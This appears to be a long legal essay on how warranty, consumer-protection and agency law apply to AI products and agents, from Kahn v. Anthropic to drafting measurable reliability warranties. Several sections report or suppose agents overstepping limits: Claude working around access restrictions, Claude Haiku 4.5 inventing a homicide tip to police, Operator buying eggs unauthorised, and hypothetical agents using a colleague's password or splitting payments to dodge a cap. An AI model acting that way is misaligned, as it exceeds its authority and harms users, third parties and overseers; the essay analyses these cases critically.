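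### Kahn v. Anthropic

On November 6, 2026, Magistrate Judge Alex Tse ruled in a case about Anthropic's advertising for Claude. The company sold a Pro plan for $17 to $20 a month and two more expensive plans, Max 5x for $100 and Max 20x for $200. It advertised the Max plans on its website as offering "5x or 20x more usage" than Pro. Karl Kahn subscribed to Pro from about June 2025, upgraded to Max 5x in January 2026 and moved to Max 20x in April, according to the *Kahn v Anthropic PBC Complaint* (2026). He and another subscriber, Solomon Smith, sued on behalf of a proposed class of Max customers.

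The multiples applied to each five-hour session. Claude also has weekly limits, which did not rise in the same proportion. The plaintiffs calculated the weekly ratios for one model, Sonnet 4, and the *Order on Motion to Dismiss* from the US District Court for the Northern District of California repeats them. The last column below shows each plan's price divided by its alleged weekly ratio.

| Plan | Price per month | Advertised multiple of Pro | Alleged weekly multiple | Price per Pro-sized weekly allowance |
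|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pro | $20 | 1 | 1 | $20 |
| Max 5x | $100 | 5 | 3.5 | $29 |
| Max 20x | $200 | 20 | 6 | $33 |

A customer who assumed the advertised multiples applied to the whole month would have expected Max 20x to cost $10 per Pro-sized allowance, half the price of Pro. On the plaintiffs' figures, each Pro-sized allowance on Max 20x cost two-thirds more than Pro. Kahn also alleged that one full session on Max 20x could use 15% of the weekly allowance, so about seven sessions would exhaust it.

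Anthropic replied that it had "never promised" fixed usage rates (Law360, *Anthropic Says It 'Never Promised' Fixed Claude Usage Rates*). It also argued that customers should read the multiples as per-session. An asterisk on the sales page led to a note that limits applied, but the explanation about sessions was two links away. Tse reasoned that because customers pay by the month, they could reasonably expect the multiple to apply to the whole month.

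The test Judge Tse applied was whether a significant portion of the targeted consumers, acting reasonably, could be misled. Courts rarely dismiss a case on that test before hearing evidence, and at this stage the judge had to take the plaintiffs' allegations as true. The ruling therefore does not establish that Anthropic misled anyone or that the weekly ratios are correct.

Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly must face claims its Claude Max ads misled users*, sets out what happened to the claims.

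| Claim | Result |
|---|---|
| Negligent misrepresentation | Goes ahead |
| Breach of contract | Goes ahead |
| California's Consumers Legal Remedies Act (Smith) | Goes ahead |
| The same act (Kahn) | Dismissed for too little detail that Kahn's use was personal, not commercial |
| California's laws on unfair competition and false advertising | Dismissed |
| Breach of the duty of good faith, over tightening limits during a billing period | Dismissed |

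Tse allowed the plaintiffs to amend the dismissed claims by December 2. If they did not, Anthropic had to respond by December 16, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic faces lawsuit over Claude Max 20x advertising* (2026).

None of the claims in the order is for breach of warranty. That is unsurprising, because a Claude subscription is probably a service and Anthropic's consumer terms disclaim warranties. But the contract claim could protect customers in much the same way. If the advertised multiple became a term of the contract, Anthropic is liable to its customers for falling short of it, however careful it was. The furniture maker could also bring a contract claim, but Kahn's difficulty suggests a business could not use the Consumers Legal Remedies Act.

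The case also concerns how much customers could use Claude, rather than how it behaved. The ratio between two weekly limits should be checkable from Anthropic's own records. A claim that Claude is honest or careful would be much harder to check, so *Kahn* is little evidence of whether a court would enforce one.

The dismissal of the good-faith claim may matter for other AI subscriptions, because companies can change an online service after the customer has paid. Two Perplexity users have filed a proposed class action alleging that the company sharply reduced its services midway through fixed-term subscriptions, according to Law360's *Perplexity AI Limits Research Tool's Functions, Users Claim*.

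### Tesla's driver assistance

Buyers of Tesla's driver assistance sued for breach of express and implied warranty and lost those claims. Thomas LoSavio paid $8,000 in January 2017 for a "Full Self-Driving" package. He and four other buyers sued in September 2022, arguing that Tesla had kept describing fully self-driving cars as imminent but had never delivered one.

*Order Granting Motion to Compel Arbitration, Granting Motion to Dismiss* (Gilliam, 2023) sent the other four buyers to arbitration. They had ordered their cars by clicking a button below a link to Tesla's order agreement, whose arbitration clause expressly covered "claims related to statements about our products". LoSavio had opted out of arbitration but had waited more than five years to sue, longer than the time limits of two to four years. The judge thought LoSavio could presumably have noticed the system's limitations on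 every drive. Tesla's later announcements did not extend the time, since LoSavio had not claimed to have seen them or bought anything because of them.

LoSavio received permission to amend the complaint. In May 2024 another judge, Rita Lin, allowed some fraud and negligence claims over the 2016 statements to continue but threw out the express and implied warranty claims (Daily Journal, *Tesla must face lawsuit over self-driving technology, judge rules*, 2024).

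By August 2025 LoSavio's case rested on three California consumer statutes and on claims of fraud, negligent misrepresentation and negligence, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Redacted Order Certifying Classes and Appointing Counsel* (2025). Lin let two groups of Californian buyers of the Full Self-Driving package sue together: those who bought it between October 2016 and May 2017, and those who bought it between then and July 2024 and had opted out of arbitration. Lin excluded buyers of the cheaper Enhanced Autopilot package because its main features did not depend on full self-driving, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Drivers Can Pursue Class Action Over Self-Driving Claims, Judge Rules* (2025). In 2026 David Waller filed a related *Class Action Complaint* (2026) for a proposed nationwide class.

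The time limit for warranty claims normally runs from delivery, so a buyer who waits too long for a promised software update can lose the claim. Under section 2-725 of the UCC, the period starts later only if the warranty explicitly extends to future performance, and a forecast on social media may not be explicit enough.

### Apple's delayed features

In May 2026 Apple agreed to pay $250 million to settle *Landsheft v. Apple*, a class action over its marketing of AI features for the iPhone, including an improved Siri. The Next Web describes the claims as false advertising and unfair competition under California law. Apple admitted no wrongdoing, and because the case settled, no court ruled on whether its advertisements bound the company.

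The NAD had already reviewed the same campaign. In April 2025, it objected to an "Available Now" banner above features that Apple released in stages over six months, and it did not think footnotes solved the problem. The NAD's recommendations are voluntary, but Apple withdrew a video, and the plaintiffs quoted the findings in their amended complaint.

The plaintiffs estimated the loss with a consumer survey, which attributed 5.5% of the phone's price to the marketing of the improved Siri, according to Loeb & Loeb. That is about $61 on an average price of $1,110, or $2.26 billion across 37 million devices. In a warranty case, the $61 could serve as the difference between the phone's value as warranted and as delivered. The $250 million settlement comes to less than $7 per device. Owners who submit a claim will get $25, which could rise to $95, according to MacRumors' *Apple to Pay $250 Million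 to Settle Class Action Over Delayed Siri Features* (2026). The fund could pay $25 on at most 10 million devices, so it can cover that payment only if most owners don't submit claims.

Apple argued that it had disclosed the staged release and that people buy iPhones for many reasons besides Siri. It also argued that buyers suffer no loss once the feature arrives, citing a 2013 case against Hewlett-Packard in which a software update had ended a similar claim. This argument should be weaker against a warranty claim under Article 2, because section 2-714 compares the goods' actual value with their value as warranted at the time the buyer accepts them. If courts accepted the argument, companies could sell AI features well before they worked and owe nothing for the delay.

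### The Federal Trade Commission

The FTC can act without a customer lawsuit. Since late 2024, it has used its ordinary power over deceptive advertising to bring or resolve more than a dozen AI-related cases. Loeb & Loeb summarise several that concern performance.

| Company | What it claimed | The FTC's objection | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolv | Its scanner finds weapons and ignores harmless items | Evolv lacked support for the claim | November 2024: clients may cancel their contracts |
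| IntelliVision | Its facial recognition has no racial or gender bias | Tests showed difficulty with certain groups | January 2025: final order |
| DoNotPay | Its chatbot works at the level of a human lawyer | No lawyers tested its quality | February 2025: $193,000 and notice to subscribers |
| Workado | Its detector is over 98% accurate | Testing showed 53% | April 2025: proposed order against accuracy claims without reliable evidence |
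| accessiBe | Its tool makes websites meet accessibility guidelines | The tool could not do so | April 2025: $1 million |
| Growth Cave | Its software automates nearly all the work of running an online course | Users did most of the work by hand | January 2026: judgment of nearly $50 million |
| Air AI | Its agent replaces human customer-service staff | Customers lost as much as $250,000 | March 2026: $18 million judgment and a marketing ban |

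The cases against DoNotPay and Workado show that the FTC's approach gives companies a more direct reason than warranty law does to measure how reliable their systems are. The FTC expects a company to have evidence before it makes a claim, so a developer that advertises an accuracy figure without testing it can face enforcement even if the figure turns out to be right. Under warranty law, a seller whose untested figure turns out to be right has not breached the warranty.

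Evolv's clients could leave their contracts, and Workado had to stop making unsupported claims, but neither remedy would repay a customer for business losses caused by the product's failure. FTC enforcement depends on who runs the agency. In December 2025 the FTC set aside its 2024 order against Rytr, an AI writing tool, after deciding that the original complaint had not met its standards.

### Safety disclosures required by law

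A company can choose not to advertise, but new laws require the developers of the most capable models to publish safety information. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to Pao and colleagues, developers must publish a safety framework, review it every year, and publish and justify any material change within 30 days. They must also publish a transparency report by the time they deploy a model, and a system card can serve as that report.

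Other reports go only to regulators. Developers must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, normally every three months, and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The act prohibits materially false or misleading statements in these reports.

These duties create a risk of liability for misrepresentation because the published documents can be wrong and because outsiders can compare them with the company's advertising. Suppose the invoice developer advertised an agent that "always" asks before paying a new account, but its transparency report recorded that the agent failed to ask in 2% of tests. A customer could use the report to prove that the advertisement was false, and perhaps that the developer knew it.

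Cruise's investors used official records to challenge the company's public statements. In October 2023, one of its cars hit a pedestrian and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise publicly suggested that the car had stopped on impact, but it had to tell regulators what had actually happened. The court compared the two accounts and found that they differed enough for a fraud claim to proceed. Pao and colleagues expect the new AI laws to lead to more such comparisons.

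It is less clear whether a compulsory disclosure can itself be a warranty. Section 2-313 contains no exception for facts a seller must publish by law, so a test result in a published system card could count if the buyer saw it before the purchase. A confidential report to a regulator could not be part of the bargain, although it might later serve as evidence. One recent ruling suggests that judges may consider compulsory disclosures useful to buyers. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend a California law on disclosing training data while the AI company xAI challenged it, reasoning that consumers could use the information to assess a model's quality and reliability.

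### Does liability make companies say less?

A company can avoid breaking a promise by improving its product, but weakening the promise is usually cheaper. If courts enforce "pays 99.9% of invoices correctly" and ignore "outstanding accuracy", a cautious developer will advertise "outstanding accuracy", and its customers will know less than before about how well the product works.

Lawyers such as Pao and colleagues recommend plain, nontechnical language in public statements because a court is less likely to measure it against a definition. They also suggest checking statements to investors for words such as "all", "every" and "fully". They note that courts often treat general statements about safety as puffery. Cruise would have been better off, at least on this point, if its executives had never mentioned Level 4.

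The objection is much weaker for false claims. Workado's customers lost nothing useful if the company stopped advertising 98% accuracy, because the figure misled them about the product. When a claim is true, a developer can promise slightly less than the system achieves instead of promising nothing. If the invoice agent handles 99.9% of typed invoices correctly but only 98% of handwritten ones, a developer worried about liability could promise 98% overall, or 99.5% for typed invoices only. Either promise leaves the developer some margin and gives a buyer more information than "outstanding accuracy" would.

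A developer will make a specific promise about its system only if the promise brings in enough business to cover the expected cost of warranty claims. Software buyers rarely penalize silence in the way Grossman's theory predicts, so many developers will prefer to stay vague. If developers could not disclaim the implied warranty of merchantability, they would gain less from vagueness, because they would be held to the usual standard of the trade whatever they said.

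The effect of liability on candid safety reporting is a greater concern than its effect on advertising. Disclosing a model's failures wins few sales, so even a small legal risk might persuade a company not to do it. Warranty law should not create that risk, because a company that admits a fault has not promised that the fault is absent. The risk comes from lawsuits that depend on what the company knew, in which its own findings become evidence against it, as Timberline's memo about its bidding software did. Laws like the RAISE Act partly address this by requiring companies to report, but a developer can still comply with a vague report unless the law also specifies what it must measure.

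Anthropic's response to the dispute over its Max plans is a small piece of evidence against the objection. It renamed the plans about a week before the ruling in *Kahn*. According to Radar Digital, the $100 plan now offers five times Pro's usage per session and per week, and the $200 plan offers ten times Pro's weekly usage. The lawsuit may not have caused the change, but the new description is more precise than the one the plaintiffs complained about. *Claude更名Ultra，已驗證帳號取消五小時額度限制* (林, 2026) reports that the weekly limits stayed the same, so customers got a clearer description of the weekly allowance they already had.

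## What changes when AI systems act for their users?

The drafters of Article 2 were thinking of products that people operate. An AI agent operates other things, such as bank accounts and websites, often on instructions that its user writes long after buying it. If we again assume that Article 2 covers the agent and that the developer has no valid disclaimer, a court would have to decide what an agent is for and whose purposes its developer had reason to know.

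### The ordinary purpose of a general-purpose agent

The invoice agent is an easy case because its ordinary purpose is to pay invoices. But many developers sell agents that can use almost any website or program, and customers have them book flights, sort email and fill in forms. Merchantability requires goods to be fit for their ordinary purposes, and it is not obvious what those are for such a general agent.

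A customer could argue that an AI agent's ordinary purposes include anything a person can do on a computer. That reading is too broad, because it would make the developer liable if an agent on a $20 subscription failed to design a safe bridge, which is far more than the trade or the price would lead anyone to expect. The developer could argue instead that a general-purpose agent has thousands of particular purposes and no ordinary one, so merchantability never applies. This argument also fails, because a laptop is a general-purpose product too, and people know roughly what it should do.

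A court would probably look at what customers commonly use an AI agent for and what examples the developer shows them. If the developer's website suggests using the agent to pay bills and a third of customers do so, paying bills is an ordinary purpose. A customer who wants the agent to value antique furniture would probably have to rely on the fitness warranty.

Whatever its task, an agent should follow the instruction, keep within its permissions and stop or ask when it can't go on. A court could treat these requirements as part of the ordinary purpose of any agent, much as it would expect any vehicle to brake. The court would then not need to list the agent's proper tasks. This reading also brings merchantability close to what AI developers call alignment, the degree to which a system pursues what its developer and user intend, including in situations nobody specified.

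### Doing the job without permission

Suppose a supplier changes banks and its new account number is behind a login that the invoice agent doesn't have. The agent finds an employee's saved password, logs in, copies the number and pays the right supplier the right amount. The task succeeds, but the furniture maker never allowed the agent to use that password.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude worked around a restriction to reach data behind an access token or a fee. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic calls most of the behaviour in the report "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't complete a task as given. Anthropic found that the cases had minimal real-world impact.

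A buyer could argue that an agent that borrows passwords is unfit for its purpose, even though the developer would say it is fit because it pays the right supplier. A California appeals court rejected a similar defense in *Isip v. Mercedes-Benz USA* (2007), where the carmaker contended that a car is merchantable if it provides transportation. The court thought that a car that lurches, clanks and emits smoke is not fit just because it reaches its destination. The agent's buyer has at least as strong an argument as the car's buyer, because it is paying for work it doesn't have to watch, and an agent that borrows passwords has to be watched.

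The trade standard could still defeat the claim. In *Step-Saver*, Wyse's terminals passed partly because rival terminals had the same fault, and many agents may occasionally work around restrictions. But a fault can be common without being acceptable to buyers, especially if they rarely find out about it. (How often a given agent does this is a separate problem of measurement.)

The court would also need a way to decide which actions were unauthorised, since nobody writes down every limit. Under the law on human agents, an agent has implied authority to do what they could reasonably believe their boss would agree to. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) gives the example of an assistant told to get an urgent document to an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning. The assistant sends it by FedEx for $150, although UPS would have cost $100. Because the boss named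 no price and was in a hurry, the assistant could reasonably believe that the boss would agree. By the same test, a bookkeeper who lacked an account number could reasonably phone the supplier to ask for it, but could not log in as a colleague.

A furniture maker that has lost no money can still claim the difference in value. If a clerk must spend five hours a week reading the agent's activity log, at $30 an hour, the agent costs $7,800 a year more to use than one that respects its limits. The furniture maker could claim this modest sum before the agent does something worse.

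### A purpose stated after the sale

The fitness warranty depends on what the seller has reason to know "at the time of contracting". A customer who wants shoes for climbing mountains tells the seller before buying them. But a company that signs up for a general-purpose agent in January may not think of a particular purpose until March, when it might write, "Pay the deposit for the Milan trade fair by Friday, or the organiser will give away our stand." The developer's computers receive the instruction, but none of the developer's employees read it.

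A court could reasonably treat the instruction as notice to the developer. Under the UCC's general rule on notice, an organisation can have notice of a fact that the employee handling the transaction never learned, if reasonable routines for passing on important information would have brought it to that employee's attention. A developer that designs a product to receive its customers' purposes in writing can hardly claim that it had no way of learning them. The customer also relies on the agent to recognise a job it can't do, as a shopper would rely on a knowledgeable shop assistant.

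Statements made after the customer signs up may still support a warranty claim. If the customer pays monthly, a court could treat each renewal as a new contract, and by the April renewal the developer has reason to know about a purpose the customer stated in March. If the customer pays for each task, the relevant contract may not exist until the customer gives the instruction. Under the official comments on express warranties, an assurance given after the sale can also modify the contract. An agent's reply that it can pay the deposit by Friday might be such an assurance, if it counts as the developer's statement.

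The developer's best objection is that it agreed to the price before it could know about the risk. A customer could pay $20 on Monday and instruct the agent to handle a $2 million payment on Tuesday. This is presumably why section 2-715 limits the consequential losses a seller must cover based on what the seller had reason to know when the contract was made. The fitness warranty also rests on the seller's skill in choosing or supplying suitable goods, and by Tuesday the customer already has the goods.

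Confidentiality is a further difficulty. Customers don't want a developer's staff to read their instructions, and a rule that treated the developer as knowing what they contain might encourage staff to read them. The developer could have software screen the instructions instead, although a court might doubt that a company "knows" something that only its software has processed.

For a single purchase such as the $30,000 invoice agent, the developer probably wins on the wording of the statute. The objection about price is weaker for a subscription or a fee per task, because the developer can build an agent that declines a risky job or quotes a higher price for it. If courts treated instructions as notice in those cases, developers would have a reason to build agents that recognise the tasks they do badly.

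### Acting before anyone checks

A chatbot's wrong answer usually does no harm until somebody acts on it. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) describes the harms of such systems as "blunted" for this reason. The same fact is one of the better justifications for a broad disclaimer, because the customer can often catch a mistake more easily than the developer can.

This justification is much weaker for an agent. Suppose the invoice agent handles 1,000 invoices a month and a clerk needs two minutes to compare each one with its order. Checking every payment in advance would take about 33 hours a month. In *Mortenson*, the contractor's staff saw 19 error messages on the day of the bid and could have stopped. An agent preparing the same bid overnight might have ignored the messages and submitted it before anyone arrived. Clifford Chance's briefing *Agentic AI* (2026) warns that businesses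 often deploy agents under old contracts written for "passive, predictable software firmly under human control".

Agents also make consequential loss a larger part of the harm. *Agentic AI Liability in Autonomous Supply Chain Decisions*, from the law firm Foley, describes four ways an agent could go wrong in a manufacturer's supply chain.

| What the agent does | Why | What it costs the manufacturer |
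|---|---|---|
| Orders too much stock | It misreads duplicated demand data | Storage, write-downs and disputes over cancelled orders |
| Cuts safety stock | It relies on old supplier data | Stopped production lines and missed deliveries |
| Pays for air freight | It mistakes a data delay for a late shipment | Freight charges for nothing |
| Re-routes temperature-sensitive goods | It is avoiding a forecast bottleneck | Damaged goods and perhaps product liability |

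Older software would have recommended these actions to a planner, who might have noticed that something was wrong. When the agent acts on its own conclusions, nearly all the harm is losses that standard contracts exclude. An agent may also repeat an error that a clerk would make only once. If it saves the wrong account number, it may send a payment there every week until somebody notices.

Even without an exclusion, customers might not recover all of these losses. Unlike the developer of an invoice agent, the developer of a general-purpose agent may not have had reason to know, when it made the contract, what losses a failure could cause. It might not have expected the customer to use the agent to route refrigerated trucks.

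### Permissions and supervision

Developers can reply that the deployer decides how much harm an agent can do. The invoice agent could not have sent $80,000 to a stranger if the furniture maker had limited its payments to $10,000. Foley advises manufacturers to set limits on the money, quantities and routing changes an agent can approve without asking a person, and to insist on a manual override.

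Desai and Riedl add that online commerce already has some checks on agents. In one of their examples, a woman called Marla has an agent buy her a record player for $399. If she has asked her bank to alert her to any transaction over $250, she can try to stop the payment. If she misses the alert, she can dispute the charge. The agent also can't buy anything unless the seller's computers accept the order and the bank approves the card.

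These protections suit a shopper better than a business paying invoices. An alert at $250 would go off for most of the furniture maker's payments, and someone who gets 50 alerts a day will probably stop reading them. A business usually has no right to dispute a bank transfer the way a card customer can dispute a charge. A $10,000 limit also would not stop a $900 payment from going to the wrong account.

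The reply is correct about how much authority to give an agent, since the deployer decides that, but the deployer has little influence over whether the agent stays within that authority. Suppose the furniture maker sets a limit of $10,000 per payment and the agent, unable to send $80,000 at once, makes eight payments of $10,000. The developer should bear the full loss, because the furniture maker supervised the agent sensibly and better training might have prevented the evasion. The rule on preventable losses can deal with deployers who set no limit.

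*Acting with AI* (2026) makes a related distinction for tort law between cases in which a person uses an agent purely as a tool, cases in which the person and agent plan together, and cases of "autonomous drift". It would leave the pure tool cases to ordinary product liability. For joint planning, it borrows the test for independent contractors, which depends on who controlled the work.

In a dispute, it may be hard to find out who was responsible. Foley points out that a failure might come from the model, the data, the configuration or a lack of oversight, and that each may involve a different company. The deployer has to prove the breach and its cause, so it needs the agent's decision logs. Foley recommends a contract term that guarantees access to them.

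### When the agent speaks for its deployer

An agent can also make commitments to other people that bind its deployer. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about flights. According to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the chatbot suggested that Moffatt could apply for a reduced bereavement fare after buying the ticket. Air Canada did not allow this and refused to refund the difference.

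Air Canada argued before a British Columbia tribunal that hears small claims that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which it called a remarkable argument. It held Air Canada responsible for everything on its website, whether on an ordinary page or from the chatbot. The correct rule was elsewhere on the site, but the tribunal saw no reason customers should have to check one part of the site against another.

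Moffatt won $650.88 in damages for negligent misrepresentation (Thompson, 2024, *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man*). The claim succeeded because Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, so a more careful airline might have won. The case also offers little guidance on disclaimers, because Air Canada never gave the tribunal a copy of the tariff terms that supposedly protected it. A Canadian small-claims decision does not bind American courts.

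Under Article 2, a customer might not need to prove carelessness. Suppose a sales agent on a furniture maker's website tells a customer that an oak table can stay outdoors all winter. If a court treats the agent's words as the furniture maker's own, as a tribunal did with Air Canada's chatbot, they are an express warranty because they state a fact about the goods. If the table splits in January, the furniture maker would owe damages, even if nobody there knew what the agent had said.

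US law on electronic contracts also treats a program's actions as those of the company using it. The *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999) is a model law that every state except New York has adopted. Under section 14, which appears in the West Virginia Legislature's *Automated transaction*, two companies' electronic agents can make a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did, and an electronic agent can also make a contract with a person. The drafters wrote in their comments that the intention to contract comes from programming and using the machine. They expected that programs might one day learn from experience and rewrite their own instructions, and suggested that courts could interpret "electronic agent" accordingly.

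The furniture maker therefore can't escape a bad purchase just by showing that no employee approved it. If its agent orders 1,000 boards instead of 100, the company will probably have to pay for all of them unless the sawmill had reason to know about the mistake. The special rule for errors in Section 10 of the act protects a person who makes a mistake while dealing with somebody else's electronic agent and gets no chance to correct it. It doesn't cover a company whose own agent made the error.

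These rules give deployers a reason to care about reliability. Desai and Riedl mention a company whose AI tools quoted customers the wrong prices. Its chief executive honoured the quotes and kept testing the software to prevent more errors.

### Why an AI agent is not a legal agent

Agency law governs people (agents) who act on behalf of others (principals). In *When Agentic AI Met the Common Law of Agency* (2026), Deborah DeMott argues against applying this law to software. She was the reporter for the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), the American Law Institute's summary of the law. Eliza Mik's Jotwell review, *A Warning on Agentic AI*, sets out the argument. Agency is a relationship between two persons who both consent to it, and the agent needs assets of its own because it may have to compensate the principal or an outsider. Software can't consent and owns nothing. DeMott regards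 an AI agent as a tool that a developer creates and a user deploys, not as the legal agent of either.

Desai and Riedl also call AI agents tools. They add the practical objection that agency law controls human agents partly through the threat of lost pay, lawsuits and punitive damages, which do not deter software. They would use agency law to identify problems for engineers to solve, such as an agent's loyalty to its user. In an example from their earlier paper, a user wants an item for less than $500. The agent finds it for $425 but buys it elsewhere for $450 because its developer has a deal with the more expensive seller. A human agent who did this would break a legal duty. Desai and Riedl want developers to include such duties in the training that aligns a model with its users' interests.

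In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2026) also uses agency law and the economics of principals and agents to identify what could go wrong. Desai and Riedl criticise Kolt for concentrating on harm to the principal and overlooking the outsiders who deal with an agent, a weakness that warranty law shares.

DeMott still finds some parts of agency law useful. Under the doctrine of apparent authority, a principal is bound if its own conduct led an outsider to reasonably believe that the agent had authority. A company that presents an AI agent to the public could be liable on similar grounds, even if the agent departed from its instructions. Mik doubts that the doctrine would often apply, because a shopper on Amazon's website probably doesn't think of the shopping bot as separate from Amazon. The doctrine may also be unnecessary, since a company is already responsible for its tools.

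Deployers have another reason to be careful about asking courts to treat AI agents as legal agents: the law charges a principal with knowing what its agent knows about the agent's work. The invoice agent works for the furniture maker, so the furniture maker would be the principal, and the doctrine would not help prove that the developer knew the purpose in a customer's instruction. If the agent had recorded that the account number on an invoice did not match the supplier list, a court might find that the furniture maker knew this too. The time for notifying the developer of a breach could then start before any human had noticed the problem.

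DeMott suggests the doctrine could simplify litigation over opaque systems. Mik is more cautious, because information in a model's weights is hard to extract and people disagree about whether software can know anything. A deployer should not be charged with knowing everything in the model, but the case is harder when the agent recorded a mismatch in a readable log.

### The warranty of authority

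Agency law also has an implied warranty. Under section 6.10 of the Restatement, a person who makes a contract on someone else's behalf without the power to bind them impliedly warrants to the other party that this power exists. The person must pay for any loss the lack of authority causes the other party, including the profit it expected from the contract. The person is not liable if the supposed principal later approves the contract, if the person gave notice that they were not warranting their authority, or if the other party knew the person had no authority.

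Suppose a human buyer for the furniture maker orders $60,000 of walnut, and the company refuses to pay. The company had set the buyer's limit at $10,000 and had done nothing to suggest to the sawmill that the buyer could spend more. If the contract doesn't bind the company, the sawmill can claim its lost profit from the buyer, but it would have no buyer to sue if an AI agent had placed the order.

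The simplest solution is to hold the furniture maker to the contract. If the agent is a tool, as DeMott argues, the furniture maker placed the order itself, and the sawmill does not need a warranty of authority. The warranty would matter only if a court excused the furniture maker because the agent had gone far beyond its instructions.

In that case, the sawmill might seek compensation from the developer. The developer of the invoice agent would have a good defence, because it sold a product to the furniture maker and never claimed to act on the furniture maker's behalf. A developer that runs a shopping agent itself and tells merchants that it is buying for a user is in a weaker position. When OpenAI's Operator bought eggs without Geoffrey Fowler's permission, the shop could not see Fowler's instructions, but OpenAI had them and could change how the agent responded to them. If Fowler had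 been able to cancel the purchase on the ground that he never authorised it, the shop could reasonably have argued that OpenAI should compensate it.

A warranty from the developer would give it a direct incentive to make agents respect their limits. In Riedl and Desai's example, a human agent who has permission to spend $100 and spends $150 has to cover the extra $50. A developer that covered such amounts would save money by making its agent less likely to overspend. However, section 6.10 lets a person avoid the warranty by giving notice, so developers could send merchants a standard notice and disclaim it as easily as software sellers disclaim the warranty of merchantability.

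Merchants may get better protection from technology. Programs exchange requests through application programming interfaces (APIs), which specify what information each request must contain. Desai and Riedl argue that APIs can make an agent disclose whom it represents and how much authority it has more reliably than the threat of liability makes people disclose the same facts. If the sawmill's system required a verified spending limit with every order, it could reject the $60,000 order immediately.

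### Harm to people outside any contract

Warranties and checks at checkout don't protect people who weren't part of any transaction. On July 18, 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved homicide to a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic had told the model to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages, and one page had a tip form. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched "the description", although the site gave no description of the perpetrator, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

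The website recorded the tip as spam, and nobody forwarded it to investigators. The police learned of it only when Anthropic told them on October 7, and called the delay unacceptable. Anthropic's instructions prohibited purchases, logins, new accounts, destructive submissions and the entry of personal data, but they did not rule out sending in ordinary forms. The model still went too far by the test of implied authority, because no reasonable employee would have concluded from these instructions that they were free to invent a witness statement.

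The police had no warranty claim. Anthropic was running its own model in a test, so there was no sale, and section 2-318 only extends a warranty that a seller has given to a buyer. The police might have a stronger claim if a business customer's agent had sent the tip in a state with Alternative C, because the developer could perhaps expect an agent that fills in web forms to affect the people who receive them. They would still have to show that Article 2 applied and that the tip had injured them. If detectives had spent 40 hours on the false lead, most states would not treat that lost time as a kind of loss that people outside the sale can recover for breach of warranty. The police would need a remedy that does not depend on a sale, such as the one Kim proposed.

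The incident also shows that Desai and Riedl's confidence in the checks built into online commerce doesn't apply everywhere. A shop has good reasons to verify a customer's card, but the police want tips from strangers and can't demand much proof of identity without discouraging witnesses. A spam filter seems to have stopped this tip, though a more detailed and plausible one might have passed.

Anthropic responded by turning off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. It also said it was changing its training to make the behaviour less likely. The police had no warranty claim, so Anthropic must have had other reasons for these changes, probably including its reputation and its relations with government.

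## Can an AI agent's behaviour be measured well enough to warrant?

A developer that promises to repay its customers' losses needs to know how often its agent will cause them. If the developer expects one wrong payment in 10,000 and the true rate is one in 100, claims will cost a hundred times what it planned. The customer needs a promise specific enough to enforce. Developers can meet both needs for routine work such as paying invoices, but this gets much harder as the work becomes less predictable.

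### What the promise must specify

Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) argue in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that a reliability claim is valid only with a clear definition of failure, stated operating conditions and documented evidence. A contract also needs a threshold, a remedy and exclusions. An outline of a warranty for the invoice agent might look like this.

| Term | Draft |
|---|---|
| Task | Match each invoice to its order and pay the supplier the amount due |
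| Conditions | Typed invoices from suppliers on the customer's approved list, with a second approval for payments above $50,000 |
| Metrics | Payments to the wrong account, in the wrong amount or made twice, as a share of all payments; invoices the agent refers to a clerk, as a share of all invoices |
| Thresholds | In any six months, at most 0.1% wrong payments and 5% referrals |
| Testing | An independent tester uses new invoices before delivery and after every material update; after that, the customer's bank records decide |
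| Remedy | The developer repays each wrong payment that the bank cannot recover, up to $250,000 a year; if the agent misses a threshold, the customer may return it for a full refund |
| Records | The developer logs every payment and gives the customer access for four years |
| Exclusions | Wrong details the customer entered, and payments a clerk approved after the agent reported a mismatch |

Under this draft, the furniture maker would recover its $80,000 unless a clerk had approved the payment despite a warning. The contract would also have to state that its usual exclusion of consequential loss does not apply to these repayments.

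Repaying each wrong payment compensates the customer without requiring an estimate of the failure rate, while the threshold lets the customer get rid of an agent that is worse than described. For a customer with 1,000 invoices a month, the threshold allows six wrong payments out of 6,000 over six months. An agent with a true error rate of 0.2% would exceed six about 95% of the time, and one with a rate of 0.05% would exceed it about 3% of the time. One month is too short for a fair test, because the threshold would allow one wrong payment and the agent with the 0.2% rate would pass about 40% of the time.

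Developers will want relief when the customer causes the problem. Mayer Brown's *Key Contract Issues in Agentic AI Implementation and Integration Deals* (2026) recommends listing what the developer needs from the customer, such as access to data and timely decisions. The law firm would grant relief only if the developer reports the problem promptly, carries on with the unaffected work and shows that the problem caused the missed target. Under that rule, a customer's outdated supplier list would excuse the developer only for the payments that went wrong because of it.

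### What a clean test record proves

Suppose the agent gets a share p of its payments wrong and a tester tries it on n independent invoices. The chance of seeing no errors at all is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest error rate that a clean record leaves plausible, at 95% confidence, is the one at which this chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

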